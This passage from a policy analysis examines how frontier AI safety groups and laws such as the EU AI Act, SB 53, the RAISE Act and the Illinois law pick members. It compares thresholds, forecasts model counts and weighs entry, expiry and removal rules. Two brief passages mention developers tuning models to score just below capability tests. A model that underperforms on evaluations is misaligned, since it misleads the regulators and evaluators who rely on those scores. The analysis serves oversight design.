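| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Not used | The European Commission can amend it |
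| California | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million for heavier duties | A state department recommends changes every year |
| New York | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million for heavier duties | A state office can recommend changes every year from 2028 |
| Illinois | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million for heavier duties | A state agency can recommend changes every year from 2029 |

The EU figure comes from the European Commission's *Article 51*, the text in force since July 2026. The California figure comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI policy documents. The Illinois figures come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version of the bill earlier than the one the governor signed.

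#### Compute

Developers can tell in advance whether they will pass a compute threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the AI Act is written on this assumption, because training a large model takes so much planning. A group can therefore admit a developer before its model exists, which is the best time to agree on tests and security.

But compute is only a rough guide to danger. A common estimate multiplies six operations by the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens, the fragments of text that a model learns from. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

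6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is a third of the EU's threshold. Yet DeepSeek built its R1 model on V3, and R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and coding. The threshold can also cover models that have become harmless by comparison. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold, although much smaller models have since overtaken it.

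Distillation can also keep a model below the threshold, because the copy needs much less training than the original. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that New York's original law also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amended law lacks that clause, so the distilled models that worry the Frontier Model Forum's members could fall outside it.

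#### Revenue

Revenue indicates whether a developer can afford its duties. In California, every developer above the compute threshold must publish a basic report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a full safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. This spares small companies much of the cost, even though their models can be just as dangerous.

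The revenue test is worst at catching well-funded start-ups. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how the state replaced its spending test with California's revenue test. A laboratory that had spent $300 million on computing power, trained a frontier model and earned $50 million would count as a large developer under the original law, since its spending exceeded $100 million, but not under the amended one. Because the laws use the previous calendar year's revenue, a laboratory that first passes $500 million during 2027 takes on the heavier duties only in 2028.

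Counting affiliates' sales prevents a rich parent company from avoiding the heavier duties by placing its AI work in a subsidiary with few sales of its own.

#### Capability

A capability test measures what a model can do, which is what matters for most of the risks. Article 51 treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that it has them. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a company whose model exceeds the threshold can try to show that the model does not pose such a risk.

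One drawback of basing membership on capability tests is that nobody can fully test a model before its developer has trained it. A developer that wants to avoid membership also has a reason to make its model look weak. And a general score can miss a specialised danger, such as a biology model that is poor at everything except designing pathogens.

Whoever chooses the tests gains power over rivals. According to 李, SAFA itself would write the criteria for which models need evaluation. An outside body could choose the tests instead, but it would need the developers' knowledge of where their models are dangerous.

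The EU probably has the best order available, using compute to identify projects early and then tests to correct the result. Revenue is useful for deciding who pays, and New York already divides the cost of running its scheme among large developers.

### How many models would cross each threshold

More models pass a fixed compute threshold every year as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many will do so. They projected the world's AI computing power, which in their central case grows about fourfold a year, and assumed that 30–40% of it would go to training models that developers release. They then divided that share among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

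The table shows their median forecast for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

| Training compute | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| More than 10²⁶ FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| More than 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| More than 10²⁸ FLOP | 0 | 3 (0–8) |

In April 2025 there were about 30 public models above the EU's threshold and two above California's. Developers of closed models seldom publish their training compute, so the forecast is hard to check against later counts. The actual numbers for 2020–2023 fell within its 90% ranges, but that is a weak test because Kumar and Manning used data from those years to build it. Their main source lists only notable models, so the forecast's medians are more likely to be too low than too high.

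The number of models can overstate the number of potential members, because one company may release a dozen models. Kumar and Manning's method roughly indicates how many developers could compete at the largest scale. If the year's largest training run uses half of the computing power that goes into all released models, at most two developers can train at that scale. If it uses 5%, as many as 20 can. Their forecast allows for any share in that range, so a group limited to the largest projects might need anywhere from two to 20 seats.

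#### A threshold that moves

A rule could instead cover every new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect this to cover a median of 14–16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. A testing body could then plan its staff and budget years ahead, though the 90% ranges run from 6 to 35 models a year.

A compute threshold that rises with the largest training run can keep the number of members stable, but it also releases developers whose models are still dangerous. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run so far. If that run used 10²⁷ FLOP, a developer preparing a model with 5 × 10²⁶ has to join. If the leader then completes a run of 10²⁸, the threshold rises to 10²⁷ and the developer no longer has to be a member, although its model would help an attacker just as much as before. Society may have adapted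 in the meantime, for instance by repairing the software flaws that such a model can find, but it can't remove the human body's vulnerability to a new pathogen in the same way. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) mentions such adaptation as one reason the set of covered models may change.

A moving threshold therefore suits limits on pace, where the concern is who could take the lead. Minimum standards against biological or cyber misuse need a fixed threshold, which officials should raise only when there is evidence that defences have improved.

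### How fast a list goes out of date

A group can use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, to calculate how often it should update its list. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A later Epoch AI estimate, for the period starting in September 2024, is 14 points a year.

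Suppose a group admits every developer within 5 points of the leader. If the leader gains 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month, the rule covers developers up to four months behind. When the leader has 160 points in January, the entry line is 155. By the next January the leader has 175 and the line should be 170, so a group that updates its list only once a year will have a line that is 15 points out of date. A developer that had 156 points and stopped improving would still be a member, while one that reached 172 in November would still be excluded. To keep the error within 5 points, the group would have to update its list every four months.

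Four months is also Epoch's estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The best Chinese open-weight developers would therefore be at the entry line, and the index is too imprecise to tell which side they fall on. For example, Epoch's 90% range for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro runs from 142.6 to 147.3, almost as wide as the 5-point margin. It overlaps the range for o1, so even the order of the two models is uncertain.

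The leading model also changes often. GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that a typical model held it for about seven weeks.

Those 17 changes were between models, and a membership list of companies goes out of date much more slowly than a list of models. OpenAI made four of the first five record-setting reasoning models in Epoch's series, and no group would have needed a new member when OpenAI's o3-pro overtook its o3.

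### The Seoul roster after two and a half years

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government organised with South Korea in May 2024, are old enough to check whether their list of signatories has kept up with the technology. The 16 signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

This comparison defines the leading developers of late 2026 as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the four Chinese companies with the strongest open-weight models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Xiaomi and Zhipu. The information on frameworks comes from METR's March 2025 count.

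| Signatories of May 2024 | Leading developer in late 2026 | Framework published by March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Yes | Yes |
| Zhipu | Yes | No |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Microsoft, Naver | No | Yes |
| IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute | No | No |

Six of today's nine leaders had signed, a good result for a list of that age. The other three are all Chinese. Xiaomi, best known for phones and cars, released its first MiMo language model only in April 2025, so anyone choosing members in 2024 had little reason to invite it. DeepSeek already had a reputation among researchers but became famous only with R1.

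The list worked better for adding companies than for removing them. The commitments don't say when a company stops being a signatory, and the official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records additions up to February 2025 but no removals. Inflection AI signed two months after Microsoft hired most of its staff, and it remains on the list although it no longer competes at the frontier.

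A month after the deadline, ten of the 16 original companies had published a framework, though xAI's was only a draft. Nvidia and Magic, an American start-up, had also published theirs after joining later. Some of the other six may have caught up since, and IBM and Mistral have signed the EU's code of practice, which can also require a framework. Still, a promise with a fixed date and no penalty had led fewer than two-thirds of the original companies to publish by then. Of the six that hadn't, Zhipu matters most because it is the only one among today's leaders.

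### Letting newcomers in

Automatic entry would have covered Xiaomi, since a developer would join as soon as it passed a threshold, whether or not anyone had heard of it. Illinois comes closest to this. In July 2026, its governor signed a law that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). In the earlier version of the bill, the audit duty begins in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

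Only a law can make membership automatic for developers that cross a threshold, because a voluntary group cannot enrol a company that doesn't want to join. The lawyer Jonathan Tam wrote in November 2026 that bills before Congress would require audits, incident reports and testing before release, but none had passed. Automatic membership also takes away a group's right to refuse a developer. That is acceptable for duties such as audits and incident reports, but not for sharing working jailbreaks. The threshold should therefore determine which developers have these duties, and a separate security check should determine what confidential material each one receives.

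A newcomer could be an observer before becoming a full member. Observers could see draft standards, receive general warnings and name someone to contact in an emergency, but they would not have access to live vulnerabilities. The group would also learn how the newcomer handles sensitive information before trusting it with more. Members may keep observers waiting for years because they prefer to share full membership with fewer others. A 12-month deadline would prevent this by requiring the group to admit the observer or give written reasons for refusing.

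### Review and expiry

Legislators have tried to keep their thresholds current through scheduled review. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether a developer could know in advance that the law applied to it and whether outsiders could verify this. But Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the state legislature must adopt any change, which could take months while the frontier moves several points.

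The EU's procedure is quicker in theory. The Commission can change the thresholds itself, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments normally have three months to object.

Each review also gives companies a chance to lobby for weaker rules. New York amended its law before it took effect. The amendment dropped the spending test and the clause on distilled models, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Lawmakers wanted to match California, and a common rule has advantages for both developers and regulators. A group could limit the risk of weakened rules by letting a technical panel adjust the threshold within a set range and reviewing duties and penalties less often.

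Expiry dates require members to show that they still belong. In New York, a large developer's disclosure statement lasts two years, and operating a frontier model there without a current one is illegal. The developer must renew it sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially. Those triggers matter more than the expiry date, since the frontier could rise by 30 index points in two years. If the Seoul commitments had expired after a year, Inflection AI would have had to renew its promise or leave the list.

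Expiry dates weaken agreements that bind a reluctant member. A developer that regrets promising to limit its pace can wait for the agreement to expire and decline to renew it, without breaking its word. Such agreements should last until the parties replace them, while permission to receive confidential warnings can safely lapse.

### Removing members

A group may want to remove a developer because it has fallen behind or because it has broken the other members' trust. A developer that has fallen behind no longer needs to take part in talks on pace, but it should keep receiving warnings for as long as people use its existing models, which may still have flaws. If a developer has leaked a jailbreak or hidden an incident, the other members will want to stop sending it anything sensitive.

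Expulsion can make the second kind of member more dangerous. An expelled member stops learning about weaknesses in its own models and no longer has to answer to the group, while its customers may not notice that it has been expelled. Under the weakest-link rule, this leaves everyone else less protected as well. A better first step is to suspend the member's access to confidential material while keeping its duties in place. The member could regain access by fixing the flaws and passing an outside security check. Expulsion makes more sense for a member that refuses the check, particularly if customers or regulators treat membership as a sign of safety.

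### Duties that grow with capability

Many arguments about who belongs become less heated when membership has several levels. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the two levels in California's law, but revenue determines which level applies, so a developer's duties can grow because it sold more subscriptions and stay the same when its next model is far more dangerous.

Members' duties could increase with the capability of their models. Every developer above the compute threshold would provide an emergency contact and report incidents. Developers would also need outside tests before releasing a model that could give real help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and would host resident evaluators once a model could carry out much of their own research. A newcomer would take on only the duties that applied to its models.

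Each step gives developers a reason to stop just below it, or to tune a model to score just below it in tests. Smaller steps weaken this incentive because less depends on each one, but they require more tests and lead to more disputes about the results. The rules could also let an evaluator place a model on the higher step when its score falls short by less than the test's margin of error.

### Whether frequent change destroys trust

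Any membership rule that follows the frontier closely faces a serious objection. Members could change often, and people share secrets with partners they expect to work with again. If the Frontier Model Forum's members had changed every few months, its lawyers might never have finished the information-sharing agreement.

A simple calculation shows when turnover does harm. Suppose two members can send each other a warning every month. Sending one costs the sender c, perhaps because it reveals something about the next model, and receiving one is worth b. If either stops sending, so does the other. Let p be the chance that both will still be members the following month. Continuing to share is worth b − c a month for as long as the partnership lasts, or (b − c)/(1 − p) on average. A member that stops gets one last warning for nothing, worth b. Sharing pays if

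p ≥ c/b.

If sharing a warning means the sender loses 1 and the recipient gains 10, the partners need at least a 10% chance of meeting again. For test results on an unreleased model, where the sender loses 8 and the recipient gains 10, they need 80%, so sharing would break down if the chance of either partner leaving exceeded 20% a month. Turnover therefore does little damage to the exchange of ordinary jailbreaks but a lot to the exchange of commercially sensitive results, which may work only between long-term partners.

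The calculation doesn't account for what former members know. A developer that leaves still knows every weakness it learned about, so its promise of confidentiality has to continue after its membership ends. The risk falls as other members fix those weaknesses, but information about their plans may stay sensitive for longer.

Groups can also follow the frontier without replacing many members. All five leading American developers of late 2026 were already on the Seoul list, and the changes since then were mostly in their models. A group could therefore keep its membership steady while updating its tests and duties every few months. It could also set different thresholds for entry and exit, admitting a developer that comes within 5 points of the leader but dropping it only after it has been more than 10 points behind for a year. A company near the entry threshold would then keep its place despite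 one poor model or an error in the index, and its partners would have at least a year's notice before it left.
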